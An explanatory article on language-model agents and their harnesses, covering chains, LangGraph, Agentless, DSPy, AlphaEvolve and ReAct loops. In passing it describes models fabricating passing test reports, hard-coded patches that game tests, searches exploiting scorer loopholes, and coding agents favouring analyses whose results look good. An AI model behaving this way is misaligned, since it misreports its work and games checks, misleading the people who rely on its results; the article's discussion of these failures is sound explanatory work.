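# Agents built from scripts that call language models: how they work, what they cost and where the agency lies

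## Language models, calls and the code around them

A language model agent is a computer program that sends text to a language model, acts on the text that comes back, and then sends more. The best-known kind is the coding agent, which *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) defines as a language-model-based system that can read files, write and run code and use command-line tools. The paper dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Code. It cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that annualized spending on AI coding applications had reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

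An agent of this sort has two main parts: a very large model, which a company trains at great expense, and ordinary software, sometimes no more than a page of it, which determines what text goes to the model and what happens to the answer. In spring 2023 a commenter on an internet forum confidently claimed that the software is mostly responsible when the combination behaves like an agent. To judge that claim, readers need to know what a model does and doesn't do when a program calls it.

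### One call

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word or a syllable, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. To generate a paragraph, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again, until it draws an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. Even the simplest chatbot therefore has some ordinary code around the model. The companies that host models run this code themselves, and developers rarely think about it.

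Developers use a model through calls, each consisting of one request to the model's programming interface (API) and the text it returns. The context is all the text the model receives in one call, and the context window is the maximum size of that text. The model can use a fact only if it is in the context or encoded in the weights.

Training sets the model's weights in two stages. Pretraining runs the model over a very large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model takes no actions at this stage, so it cannot learn from the results of acting. The AI safety researcher Eric Drexler emphasizes this in *Role Architectures* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong in which he argues that models have no agency of their own. Post-training, which covers all later training, includes further training on examples of good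 answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between outputs supply the reward. It also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where the model's output triggers tools and the reward depends on how the task turned out.

Drexler grants in a footnote that RLHF could create strong preferences in the model itself. This point deserves more than a footnote, because the models behind commercial APIs have normally been through post-training. A statement about "the model" may therefore be true of a model that has only been pretrained but false of the one a developer's script calls.

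A call doesn't change the model's weights, so two calls with the same context and settings start from the same output probabilities, whatever happened in between. Programmers call such a service stateless. Drexler writes that every conversation therefore starts from one fixed set of parameters, with no direct mechanism for long-term memory. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the program around it resends the transcript with each new message. Some providers keep the transcript on their own servers so that developers don't have to, but a program still stores that text outside the weights.

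Memory can even arise without anyone planning it. Drexler imagines a company whose system reads the internet and delivers outputs to people. Some of them post those outputs online, where the system can later read them. Information then passes from one conversation to the next without any change to the model's weights.

The code that stores the memory also carries out actions. A model can produce the text "delete the temporary files", but no file disappears until a program reads that text and deletes them. This is usually done through a tool call, which is model output in a set format that the surrounding program reads as a request to run a function, such as a search or a shell command. The harness, which many writers call the scaffold, is all the code around the model that builds its context, carries out its requests and determines when to call it again. Drexler uses the phrase "wrapper software"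 for programs that apply a model repeatedly, or that pass text between models in different roles, such as one proposing and another criticising. The harness also includes instructions that a developer writes once and the program inserts into every context, even though they are English sentences rather than code.

### A failing test

Suppose a small software library contains a function that counts the days between two dates, in a file named `dates.py`. A test asks it for the number of days from 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024. The right answer is 366, because 29 February 2024 falls in between. The function returns 365, the test fails, and someone asks a program to find out why and to repair the code. The shortest program that involves a model at all might look like this:

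```python
context = task + read("test_output.txt") + read("dates.py")
reply = call_model(context)
print(reply)
```

In one call, a competent model given the error message and the source code can correctly diagnose the fault (the function treats every year as 365 days long) and return a corrected version of the function. If the fault is where the context shows it to be, the job may need no further reasoning.

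But the corrected function is only text on a screen. The file on disk still has the fault, and nobody has rerun the test. If `dates.py` takes its leap-year rule from a second file, the model's output can at best contain a guess about that rule, because the three lines above have no step that reads the second file.

In a worse failure, the reply might end with a line reporting that all tests now pass, though no test runner produced it. Drexler notes that models trained on large bodies of text learn to model the outputs of Python interpreters and Linux terminals, so next-token prediction can easily produce a convincing imitation of a test report. The imitation can match a real report character for character, so the reply alone does not show whether the tests were run.

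With a chatbot, a person usually does the harness's job of storing results, carrying out actions and building the next context. They paste the new function into an editor, run the test, and copy the next error message back into the chat window. Replacing that person takes a few more lines of code and no knowledge of machine learning. One line writes the file, one runs the test, and one puts the output into the next call.

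It does require a test runner, though, which is neither the model nor the code that joins things together. Brooker (2025) argues on his blog that a good system can do things that no component can do alone, and much of his case rests on conventional software of this kind. His small example is counting, which a better model can also do, but at about a million times the cost per example. A larger one is Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, a product that uses a model to extract rules from a set of documents and facts from another model's response, then passes both to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver, which does the logical checking, draws on decades of work on algorithms unrelated to language models. Any division of credit between model and harness therefore has to account for these tools as well.

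### The remark of 2023

The forum comment, under Drexler's post, pointed to a Twitter thread, with a diagram, about a system composed of several model calls. The commenter saw it as a practical case of what Drexler discusses in his section on memory, in which a model does each task as a fresh trial but can read and write some lasting store. The commenter added that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had taken hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars of computing. By contrast, a very small team maintained LangChain, a popular code library for building programs on top of models, and a single developer could write a Python script that connected calls into a graph, a set of steps with rules about which may follow which. Although most of the effort had gone into the training, the commenter credited "most of the agency (and most of the useful work)" to a "relatively tiny bit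 of glue code".

Glue code is an old programmers' term for short scripts that connect larger pieces of software. The commenter uses it to mean a small harness, and others were applying it to models at about the same time. Pike's *Going Way Beyond ChatGPT* recommends "a bit of orchestration glue code" for combining models with tools that offset their weaknesses.

The commenter was very probably Max H, a LessWrong member who prefers not to post under his full name. The same sentences appear in *Steering systems* (2023), a longer essay that he lists as his own on his forum profile. The essay was online by 5 April 2023, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked to it, and he described it as his most recent post in *A decade of lurking, a month of posting* on 9 April. In the essay, he warns that if the last step is so easy, one researcher with access to a strong enough model could turn harmless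 components into a dangerous system in about an afternoon, and that proofs that each component is safe in isolation would not prevent this.

The remark packs three claims into one sentence, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- Most of the effort lies in training the model. This is a matter of working hours and money, and in principle someone can count both.
- Most of the agency comes from the glue code. No count will settle this until somebody fixes what agency is.
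- Most of the useful work comes from the glue code as well. This is a claim about performance, and testing it means changing the harness while the model stays the same, and the other way round.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. The comment offers evidence only for the claim about effort. The commenter admitted of the system in the Twitter thread, "I'm not sure how well it actually works". Max H adds in *Steering systems* that such agents might match or beat a person at tasks that consist of handling text or using services they can already reach, but that they were generally far below human level at steering towards outcomes. So in April 2023 the claim about useful work was mostly a prediction.

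Max H's own example in *Steering systems* is a hypothetical machine that searches through possible futures for one with a high score. One component predicts what the world will look like after an action, another scores the predicted worlds, and a planner picks which actions are worth exploring. A dozen or so lines of Python-like code connect them: score the current state, stop if it is good enough, otherwise get promising actions from the planner, carry them out or predict their effects, and repeat from each new state. He argues that only the connected whole steers towards anything. But he also writes that the planner does most of the work, and he suggests that a system based on a language model could serve as the planner. That division of credit is reasonable, but it is hard to square with the parenthesis about useful work, at least for this machine.

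The remark that agency "comes from" the glue code is also ambiguous. It could mean that agency first appears when a developer adds the glue code, or that the glue code supplies the agency. *Steering systems* uses the weaker wording as well as the stronger one when it says that most of the steering power "only emerges at the very last stage". The weaker reading is plainly right for the failing-test task, because no repair happens without the lines that write the file and rerun the test. But no repair happens with a much worse model behind the same lines either, so the fact that the glue code is added last does not show that it contributes the most.

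### What "agent-like" means

People who build these systems do not agree on what an agent is. In the Sequoia Capital interview *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, Chase, who created LangChain, said that defining agents is "a little bit tricky" and that people probably have different definitions. A passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog reduces an agent to a problem and a while loop, the programming construct that repeats a step until some condition ends it. That definition almost assigns agency to the code by stipulation. Drexler describes an older picture of an agent as an entity that persists, has persistent goals and learns from its actions, which would exclude most systems built from model calls. A working definition should leave open where the agency lies: a system is agent-like to the extent that it selects actions towards a goal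 in the light of their results. This is close to Max H's "steering system", which chooses among available actions to reach specified outcomes, but it makes feedback explicit and drops his condition that the system do better than a smart human. The three-line script above does not qualify, because it only prints and receives no result. A program that reruns the test and uses the new error to choose its next edit does qualify, to a modest degree. So does the chess program Stockfish, which plays towards checkmate and adjusts to every reply without needing a language model. The definition covers only behaviour, not desires or experience.

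Researchers can also measure parts of it. Gunsilius and colleagues tested whether coding agents choose a statistical analysis because its result looks good. This is selection in the light of results, but of a kind that scientists would rather avoid. They reset the agent and ran it again with the same instructions on many subsamples of the data. They then took the rate at which the agent picked its original analysis on subsamples where that analysis looked favourable, and divided it by the rate at which the agent picked it overall. A ratio of one means that favourable results made no difference to the choice. When asked for the most statistically compelling result from the data of a well-known minimum-wage study, an agent running GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis if the results looked favourable. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis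 throughout.

That contrast does not establish a difference between the two models, because Gunsilius and colleagues treat the agent as a single black box and hold the model, its tools and its settings fixed together. This suits their purpose, since a scientist who wants a trustworthy p-value does not care which part of the box did the selecting. Their ratio can show that a whole system responds to results, but someone would have to vary the model and the harness separately to find out how much each contributes to the response.

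## Fixed chains and graphs of model calls

A chain is the simplest harness that makes more than one model call. The programmer fixes the order of the steps, each step puts text from the previous one into a new prompt, and nothing the model outputs can change which step comes next. LangChain's *Concepts*, a page from an older version of the library's documentation, distinguishes chains, which have a hardcoded sequence of actions, from agents, in which the model determines which actions to take and in which order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "workflow" for systems whose calls follow predefined code paths and "agent" for those where the model directs its own process.

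Chains are a good first test of the claim about glue code because every decision about order is visible in the script. The model never chooses the next step, so such choices can't explain why a chain does well.

The idea predates the 2023 remark by a year or two. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) describes a system that lets people break a task into several model steps and inspect or edit the text passed between them. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas et al., 2022), from the company AI21 Labs, proposes a router that sends each query either to a language model or to a specialised module such as a calculator. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan et al., 2022) describes such systems mathematically as probabilistic programs whose random variables are strings of text, with each call drawing one string given the earlier ones.

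### Five patterns

Anthropic's guide describes five patterns the company has seen in production. It gives a lot of advice on when to use each pattern and rather little on how each fails, but most of the failures follow from how the patterns are built.

Prompt chaining suits a task that splits cleanly into fixed steps. For example, one call might write a release note for a code change, and a second call might translate the note into German. The programmer can put a check, which Anthropic calls a gate, between the two calls. The typical failure is an early mistake that carries through to later steps. If the note describes a feature that doesn't exist, the second call accurately translates the false description, because its input doesn't include the code.

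Routing sorts a mixed stream of inputs, such as messages to a customer service desk. A model or an older kind of classifier labels each input, and the code sends it to the prompt, tools or model meant for that label. Anthropic's examples include sending easy questions to a small, cheap model and unusual ones to a stronger model. The main risk is a wrong label. If the classifier labels a refund request as a technical fault, the technical branch will answer the wrong question, even if it works well.

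Calls can run in parallel in two ways, sectioning and voting. In sectioning, the code divides the input into independent pieces, runs a call on each and joins the results. This fails when the pieces are not independent, for example when two calls change the same function in incompatible ways. In voting, several calls attempt the same task and the code combines their answers by a rule. Anthropic suggests voting for finding security holes in code, with several calls reviewing the code under different prompts. A rule that flags the code when any one call reports a problem will catch more holes but also raise more false alarms. Voting does little to correct a mistake that all the calls make.

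The orchestrator-workers pattern is for tasks whose parts nobody can list in advance, such as a code change that might touch two files or twenty. A central call reads the task and writes a list of subtasks, the code starts a worker call for each, and a final call merges their results. If the central call leaves out a necessary subtask, no worker does it, and the final output may look complete even though that work is missing.

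In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the code passes the criticism back for a new draft until the evaluating call accepts one. Willison highlights an example from Anthropic's accompanying code, in which one call writes a program and another reviews it, repeating until the second approves it. Because the reviewer is also a model call, it can accept a plausible bug or keep finding faults indefinitely, so it is sensible to cap the number of rounds and, for code, to run the program as well.

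In the last two patterns, less of the order is fixed in advance. The orchestrating call determines how many workers run and what each one works on, and the evaluating call determines when to stop. The programmer still fixes the kinds of step and which can follow which. The orchestration policy is the rule for choosing the next call, given what the model has just written. In a plain chain this policy doesn't depend on the model's output, and in a router it depends on a single label.

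Each extra call takes more time and money, so Anthropic advises developers to start with one good call and add steps only when they measurably help. A 2026 survey of the field, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, still treats the amount of autonomy as a practical choice for each task, and cites a recommendation to test first whether a single call with retrieved documents and examples is enough.

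### Chains in LangChain, graphs in LangGraph

LangChain appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, according to Bergmann and Stryker, in *What is LangChain?* Chains are the core of its workflows. In the older versions that they describe, the most basic chain, a class named `LLMChain`, joined a model to a prompt template, which is a piece of text with blanks that the program fills in at each call. Another class, `SimpleSequentialChain`, fed the output of one function into the next. Newer versions let the programmer join the parts with a vertical bar:

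```python
diagnose = diagnosis_prompt | model | StrOutputParser()
repair   = repair_prompt | model | StrOutputParser()

diagnosis = diagnose.invoke({"error": error, "source": source})
patch     = repair.invoke({"diagnosis": diagnosis, "source": source})
```

The first line defines a chain that fills in the template, sends it to the model, and takes the text out of the reply. The last two lines run the chain. Ordinary Python could do this in about as many lines, and Anthropic recommends that developers start that way. Libraries like this one can hide the prompts and replies, which makes faults harder to find. Anthropic reports that wrong assumptions about the underlying code are a common source of customer error.

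A straight sequence becomes awkward once a program has to branch or go back. LangChain's companion library, LangGraph, therefore represents a program as a graph. LangChain defines three parts in the LangGraph documentation. The state is a shared record that every step can read. Nodes are functions that do some work and return updates to the state, and edges determine which node runs next. A normal edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge runs a small function to choose one. A program that proposes a repair, tests it, and tries again up to three times looks like this:

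```python
def after_test(state):
    if state["passed"] or state["attempts"] == 3:
        return END
    return "propose"

graph = StateGraph(State)
graph.add_node("propose", propose_patch)
graph.add_node("test", run_test)
graph.add_edge(START, "propose")
graph.add_edge("propose", "test")
graph.add_conditional_edges("test", after_test)
```

The state here holds the source code, the latest patch, the test output and a count of attempts. Only `propose_patch` calls a model. A new value returned by a node replaces the old one unless the programmer has attached a reducer, a function that combines the two (for instance by adding new messages to a list). For the orchestrator-workers pattern, the `Send` command starts the same node once for each item on a list whose length is unknown until the program runs. By default, LangGraph stops a run only after 10,007 rounds, so a badly written loop can cost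 a lot of money before it reaches the limit.

The function `after_test` reads a value from a test runner, so the programmer's rule determines when to stop. If the programmer changed the function to read a field called `verdict`, in which the model writes "done" or "try again", the model would determine when to stop, but the nodes and edges would stay the same. A diagram of connected calls, like the one that impressed the forum commenter in 2023, therefore doesn't show whether the programmer's rule or the model determines this.

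### The failing test as a chain

The repair of `dates.py` needs four steps: locate the fault, propose patches, test them, select one.

```python
names   = call_model(LOCATE + test_output + list_files())
source  = read_files(names)
patches = [call_model(PROPOSE + test_output + source) for _ in range(5)]
passed  = [p for p in patches if run_all_tests(p)]
answer  = most_common(passed) if passed else None
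```

`LOCATE` and `PROPOSE` are instructions that the programmer wrote once. The function `run_all_tests` applies a patch to a fresh copy of the library and runs every test on it. The program makes six model calls, however hard the fault is.

This short script removes two weaknesses of the single call. If the leap-year rule is in another file, the first step can name that file and the second step will read it. The model also can't substitute an invented test report for a real one, because the harness runs the tests and uses only their results.

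Suppose three of the five patches correct the leap-year rule in the same way, one breaks a different test, and one returns a hard-coded 366 whenever it receives the two dates in the failing test. The test step discards the patch that breaks a different test, but the hard-coded patch passes every test, and only the vote in the last line rules it out. If the model had produced three hard-coded patches and one correct one, the script would have picked a hard-coded patch.

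A fixed chain also cannot return to an earlier step. If the first call names only `dates.py`, the model has to guess at the contents of the missing file in all five proposals, even if each reply correctly explains that the fault must lie elsewhere. The programmer can add an edge that returns to the locating step, but has to foresee the need for it. ReAct-style loops avoid this by letting the model request another file.

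### How errors add up

If a chain succeeds only when every step does, and the steps fail independently, the chain's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. A chain of ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Adding a check and one retry makes a step much more reliable. Suppose each try is right 95% of the time and the check detects 80% of errors. The step can succeed on the first try (0.95), or the first try can fail, the check detect the error, and the retry succeed (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.038). The step therefore succeeds 98.8% of the time, and a chain of ten such steps succeeds about 89% of the time.

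But these figures overstate how much the check helps, because they rest on the assumptions that it never rejects good work and that a step that has just failed is no more likely than usual to fail again. The second assumption is especially doubtful, since the step may have failed because the task was hard.

| A chain of ten steps | One step succeeds | The chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 60% |
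| Check catches 80% of errors, one retry | 98.8% | 89% |
| The same, but the check also rejects 10% of correct outputs | 98.3% | 84% |
| Check as in the second row, but a retry works only half the time | 97% | 74% |

If each call is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three independent calls is right 89.6% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384).

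Three calls to the same model with the same context are seldom independent in the way this calculation requires. The random draws on any one task are independent, but the chance of a correct answer varies between tasks, and 80% is only the average. In the extreme case, the model is always right on 80% of tasks and always wrong on the other 20%, so voting gains nothing. Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct. If the model is right 30% of the time on a task and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a vote of three lowers its success rate to 21.6%. Rewording the prompt or mixing different models can prevent some shared mistakes, but a misleading sentence in the task itself will still reach every call.

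### Agentless

In 2024 many research groups and companies were building programs that let a model explore a code repository and choose each command itself. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether that much freedom was necessary. They wrote a fixed three-phase pipeline and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from real Python projects. For each problem, a system receives a bug report and the repository it concerns, and has to produce a patch.

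The first phase narrows down where to edit. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gets the repository's tree of file names and lists suspicious files, and a text-similarity search adds to the list. The script keeps three files. It then gives the model only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and the model picks the relevant ones. Finally, the script gives the model the full code of those classes and functions, and the model lists exact places to edit. The script runs this last step four times and keeps the four answers separate. In the second phase, the model writes ten patches for each answer, 40 in all.

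The third phase selects one patch. The script has the model write tests that should reproduce the reported bug and runs them on the unrepaired code. It discards the tests that don't show the bug and keeps the most common of the rest. It then keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, narrows these to the ones that pass the new test, if any do, and selects one by majority vote.

Xia and colleagues solved 96 of the 300 problems at an average cost of 70 cents each, the best result of any open-source system at the time. SWE-agent, which let the same model, GPT-4o, choose its own commands, solved 55 at $2.53 each. This is the most favourable comparison for the fixed order. Among other agents running on GPT-4o, the open AutoCodeRover-v2 solved 92 and a closed commercial one solved 114. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed order was competitive with the model-directed loops of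 2024 and often cheaper, but not that it was better in general.

Errors accumulated from step to step. After the file step, for 81.7% of the problems, the selection still included the places that the human developers had edited. The figure fell to 58.3% after the class and function step, and to about 49% for each of the four answers after the final step. The three steps therefore kept these places in roughly 82%, 71% and 84% of the problems where they had not already been lost. A patch can sometimes fix a bug by changing code elsewhere, so these figures measure failure only approximately.

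Merging the four answers into one long context raised the last figure to 56.3%, but the number of solved problems fell from 96 to 85, apparently because the extra text made the patching step worse.

Selection also lost many correct solutions. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 problems, but majority voting alone picked a correct patch for only 77 of them, which is consistent with the model often repeating the same wrong patch. Filtering with the existing tests raised the total to 81, and adding tests written by the model raised it to 96. The system produced a test for 213 problems, but the developers' own repair passed only 94 of these tests. Although many were poor, the model's tests helped more than the existing ones, partly because the script ignores the new test when no patch passes it.

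The fixed order had a drawback. When a bug report contained no clue to the fault's location, the leading closed-source agents did better than Agentless. Xia and colleagues attributed this to the more complex search tools that agents can use.

OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and later of its o1 models, and several other teams built on it. Agentless soon lost its lead. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems vetted by human developers, Agentless with GPT-4o solved 38.8%, while a closed entry using Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49%. The two entries used different models as well as different harnesses, so we can't tell from the comparison which caused the gap. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) acknowledges that Agentless has no autonomy but still counts it as an AI software engineer because it does the work of maintaining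 software.

### Prompts that a program writes

Xia and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, as most developers of chains do. The programmer changes a sentence, runs some examples and checks whether the results improved. This is slow, and in a chain of five calls it is hard to tell which prompt caused a bad result.

DSPy, a library that Khattab and colleagues presented in 2023, automates the search. The programmer writes ordinary code that fixes the order of the calls, but describes each call only by its inputs and outputs. For example, a call might take an error message and source code and return a patch. A program called the optimizer writes the rest of each prompt. It needs example tasks and a metric, which is a function that scores the chain's final result.

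One of its standard optimizers runs the whole chain on the example tasks and records the input and output of each call. It keeps the record when the final result satisfies the metric, and it pastes some of these records into the prompts as worked examples. For the failing-test chain, the examples could be 50 old bugs and the metric could be whether all tests pass. A successful run would then give the locating step an example of an error message with the right file names, even though nobody had written down which files were right. Other optimizers also ask a model to suggest different wordings of the instructions and test combinations of them on the examples. None of these methods needs to change the model's weights.

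The method inherits any fault in the metric. If a cheating patch passes the tests, it can end up in the prompt as an example of good work. A successful run may also contain a bad step that a later step happened to correct. DSPy also complicates the claim about glue code. The instructions in a prompt count as part of the harness, but here a model may have written them and a search program chosen them. The human then contributes only the order of the steps and the definition of success.

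### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a scripted search calls a model thousands of times. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of the program. A controller then repeats six lines of code. It draws one earlier program from a database, along with a few others for inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. It sends the prompt to a model, which returns an edit. It applies the edit, scores the result, and stores the new program with its score. Programs with better scores are more likely to be starting points later.

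This comes close to the machine Max H imagined in *Steering systems*, with a few lines of code connecting a part that proposes and a part that scores. The model writes every change but doesn't determine which program to keep, which to try next or when to stop.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Strassen's 1969 algorithm. The evidence of industrial use comes from Google itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system discovered recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool in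 the design of the company's next AI chips.

The search becomes much cheaper when the model writes programs that search for mathematical objects, instead of proposing the objects itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used this approach in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which tried the system on 67 problems. They gave each program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, so one slow and expensive model call could set off a conventional search through millions of candidates. Much of the useful work in these runs therefore came from ordinary computation inside the programs, rather than from the model or the controller.

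The quality of the model matters more on some problems than on others. On a fairly simple problem about functions and their overlaps, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one whose output cost about a thirtieth as much. The cheap model needed roughly twice as many calls, so it cost far less overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, about sets of points known as Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weak one, possibly because the weak model's odd suggestions added variety.

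The harness matters as well, but its effect is harder to isolate. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and did not benefit from larger models. Novikov and colleagues had changed several things between the two systems, including the prompts, the length of the programs and the models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that outsiders can reproduce much of the method.

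Such a system most easily goes wrong in its scoring function. Georgiev and colleagues saw the search find loopholes instead of solutions. For example, if a function was supposed to be positive everywhere but the scorer tested it only at certain points, a program could earn a high score with a function that wasn't positive between them. This is the same problem as the patch that returns 366, except that the search makes thousands of attempts and so has more chances to find a gap.

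People also contribute more than the six lines show. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve was asked to find the smallest possible Nikodym set, and its first results were much larger than the smallest known. Georgiev and colleagues then told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known size. They also report that subject experts always got better results from it than other users.

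Setting up a problem usually took them no more than a few hours, but they were experienced users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked on their specifications for many months, discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the search rewarded until it produced valid solutions. The commercial version divides the labour in the same way. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the database, the prompt builder and the connecting code as parts the service provides, but the customer's problem still needs its own evaluator. Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that require manual experiments, because this kind of loop can't run without an automatic score.

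## Loops in which the model chooses the next step

In this kind of loop, the model chooses the next step, whereas AlphaEvolve's script always determines it, even though its controller calls a model thousands of times. The harness calls the model, carries out whatever action the output requests, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It stops when an output contains no request or when a budget of turns, time or money runs out. The programmer doesn't have to foresee the order or number of steps.

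### The ReAct loop

The standard version comes from *ReAct* (short for reasoning and acting), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few human-written examples of thoughts, actions and the observations that followed, and the model continued the pattern on a new problem. For questions about Wikipedia, it had three actions. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of a page, `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence containing a string, and `finish[answer]` ended the run. A thought affects only the context, where it adds text that later calls can use, such as a plan or a note that the last search found nothing useful.

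In March 2023, Willison (2023) linked to a post by the designer Matt Webb about LangChain's version of this loop. Webb noted that the price of the ChatGPT model had just fallen by 90%, which made repeated calls much cheaper.

The whole loop fits in about fifteen lines:

```python
context = [INSTRUCTIONS, TOOL_DESCRIPTIONS, task]
for turn in range(MAX_TURNS):
    reply = call_model(context)
    context.append(reply)
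    request = parse_tool_call(reply)
    if request is None:
        return reply                      # the model has stopped
    if request.name not in TOOLS:
        result = "error: no such tool"
    elif not allowed(request):
        result = "error: not permitted"
    else:
        result = TOOLS[request.name](request.arguments)
    context.append(shorten(result))
return "stopped: turn limit reached"
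```

The first line builds the context. Each pass then calls the model, looks for a tool call in the reply, runs the function and appends the result to the context. The loop appends errors as text too, so a bad request uses up a turn but doesn't crash the program. `shorten` cuts down long outputs, such as a 10,000-line log.

The original ReAct harness had to extract actions from ordinary text, whereas current models are trained to produce tool calls. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) describes the model's part as a classification task in which it selects the tool that best suits the current step and infers the arguments from the context.

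### The failing test in a loop

The loop needs two tools to repair `dates.py`. `read_file` returns a file's contents, and `edit_file` changes a file, reruns all the tests and returns their output. The task message contains the error and a list of file names.

In the first turn, the model requests `dates.py`. That file imports its leap-year rule from `calendar_rules.py`, so the model requests `calendar_rules.py` in the second turn. The fixed chain could not have requested a second file after naming only `dates.py`. The imported rule counts a year as a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, which is right for 2000 and wrong for 2024.

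In the third turn, the model changes 400 to 4. The failing test now passes, but another fails because 1900 is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. The harness appends this result. In the fourth turn, the model writes the full rule, with its exception for most century years, and every test passes. The fifth reply explains the repair and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The programmer wrote nothing about second files or the year 1900. A strong model would probably have written the full rule straight away, but a weaker one gets another try with the evidence in its context. The harness also helped, because `edit_file` always reruns the tests and the model couldn't skip them. With a plain editing tool, the run might have ended after the third turn with the rule for 1900 broken.

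Pradas-Gómez and colleagues used the same flexibility at GKN Aerospace, which makes parts for jet engines. They gave an agent built on Claude Code a set of load data that differed from the previous delivery in four ways: the file format, the units, the names of some points on the part, and a correction factor of 1.04 for certain forces. A conventional script would have failed on the new file format, while the wrong units or a missing correction would have produced wrong numbers without an error message. The agent handled all four changes in all ten runs and left the engineering calculations to verified conventional tools.

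Ten passes in ten runs establish, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 74%. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues give this lower bound as 0.05^(1/*k*) for *k* consecutive passes. Establishing a success rate of at least 90% would take 29 consecutive passes.

### Do the thoughts help?

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct prompts with versions that had only actions or only thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, actions alone 25.7% and thoughts alone 29.4%. On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, the corresponding figures were 60.9%, 58.9% and 56.3%. On two interactive benchmarks, a text-based household game called ALFWorld and a simulated shop, ReAct beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 and 10 percentage points.

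The best HotpotQA result came from adding another rule to the harness. If ReAct had not finished within seven steps, the script switched to a majority vote over 21 answers that the model produced by reasoning alone. This raised the score from 27.4% to 35.1% with the same model. Voting without ReAct scored 33.4%, so it accounts for most of the gain.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains on ALFWorld-type tasks to close similarity between the worked examples and the new problem, rather than to the thoughts or their placement between actions. In its experiments, even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could hurt the results. This is a serious objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts improve planning, but less of an objection to the loop, since a model still has to receive the result of an action before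 it can respond to it.

### The loop as an agentic machine

O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, gives a formal account of how model and harness divide the work. An agentic machine is a triple (*S*, *p*, *h*):

- *S* is the set of states the system can be in.
- *p*, the prompt function, takes a state and returns the text that the model receives.
- *h*, the harness function, takes a state and a completion (the model's output) and returns the next state. It can also return a signal that the run has halted, or that the computation will never reach another call.

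The model is separate from the machine and assigns probabilities to completions for each prompt. In one turn, the machine in state *s* sends the prompt *p*(*s*) to the model, receives a completion *c* and moves to state *h*(*s*, *c*).

For the repair loop, the state is the context, the turn count and the files on disk. The state must include the files because *h* is deterministic, and the same test command gives different results when the files differ. The prompt function returns only the context. The harness function handles parsing, running tools, appending results and stopping.

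At a given state *x*, the orchestration policy is the map from each possible completion *c* to *h*(*x*, *c*). O'Connor calls the policy fixed, roughly, when there are successor states that no completion can reach. The repair loop's policy is fixed in this sense because no completion can delete an earlier message from the context, reset the turn count or prevent the harness from appending a result. But the model determines which file to read or change and can end the run at any turn.

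O'Connor gives three small machines as examples. Each has two states, 0 and 1, the prompt is the current state, and the model outputs 0 or 1. In the first machine, the next state is the sum of the state and the output (with 1 + 1 counting as 0), so the model can always choose either state. In the second, the next state is their product, so the model can choose either state from state 1, but the machine can never leave state 0. In the third, the next state always equals the current one, so the output has no effect, however good the model is. How much a model controls therefore depends on *h* and the current state, as well as on how good the model is.

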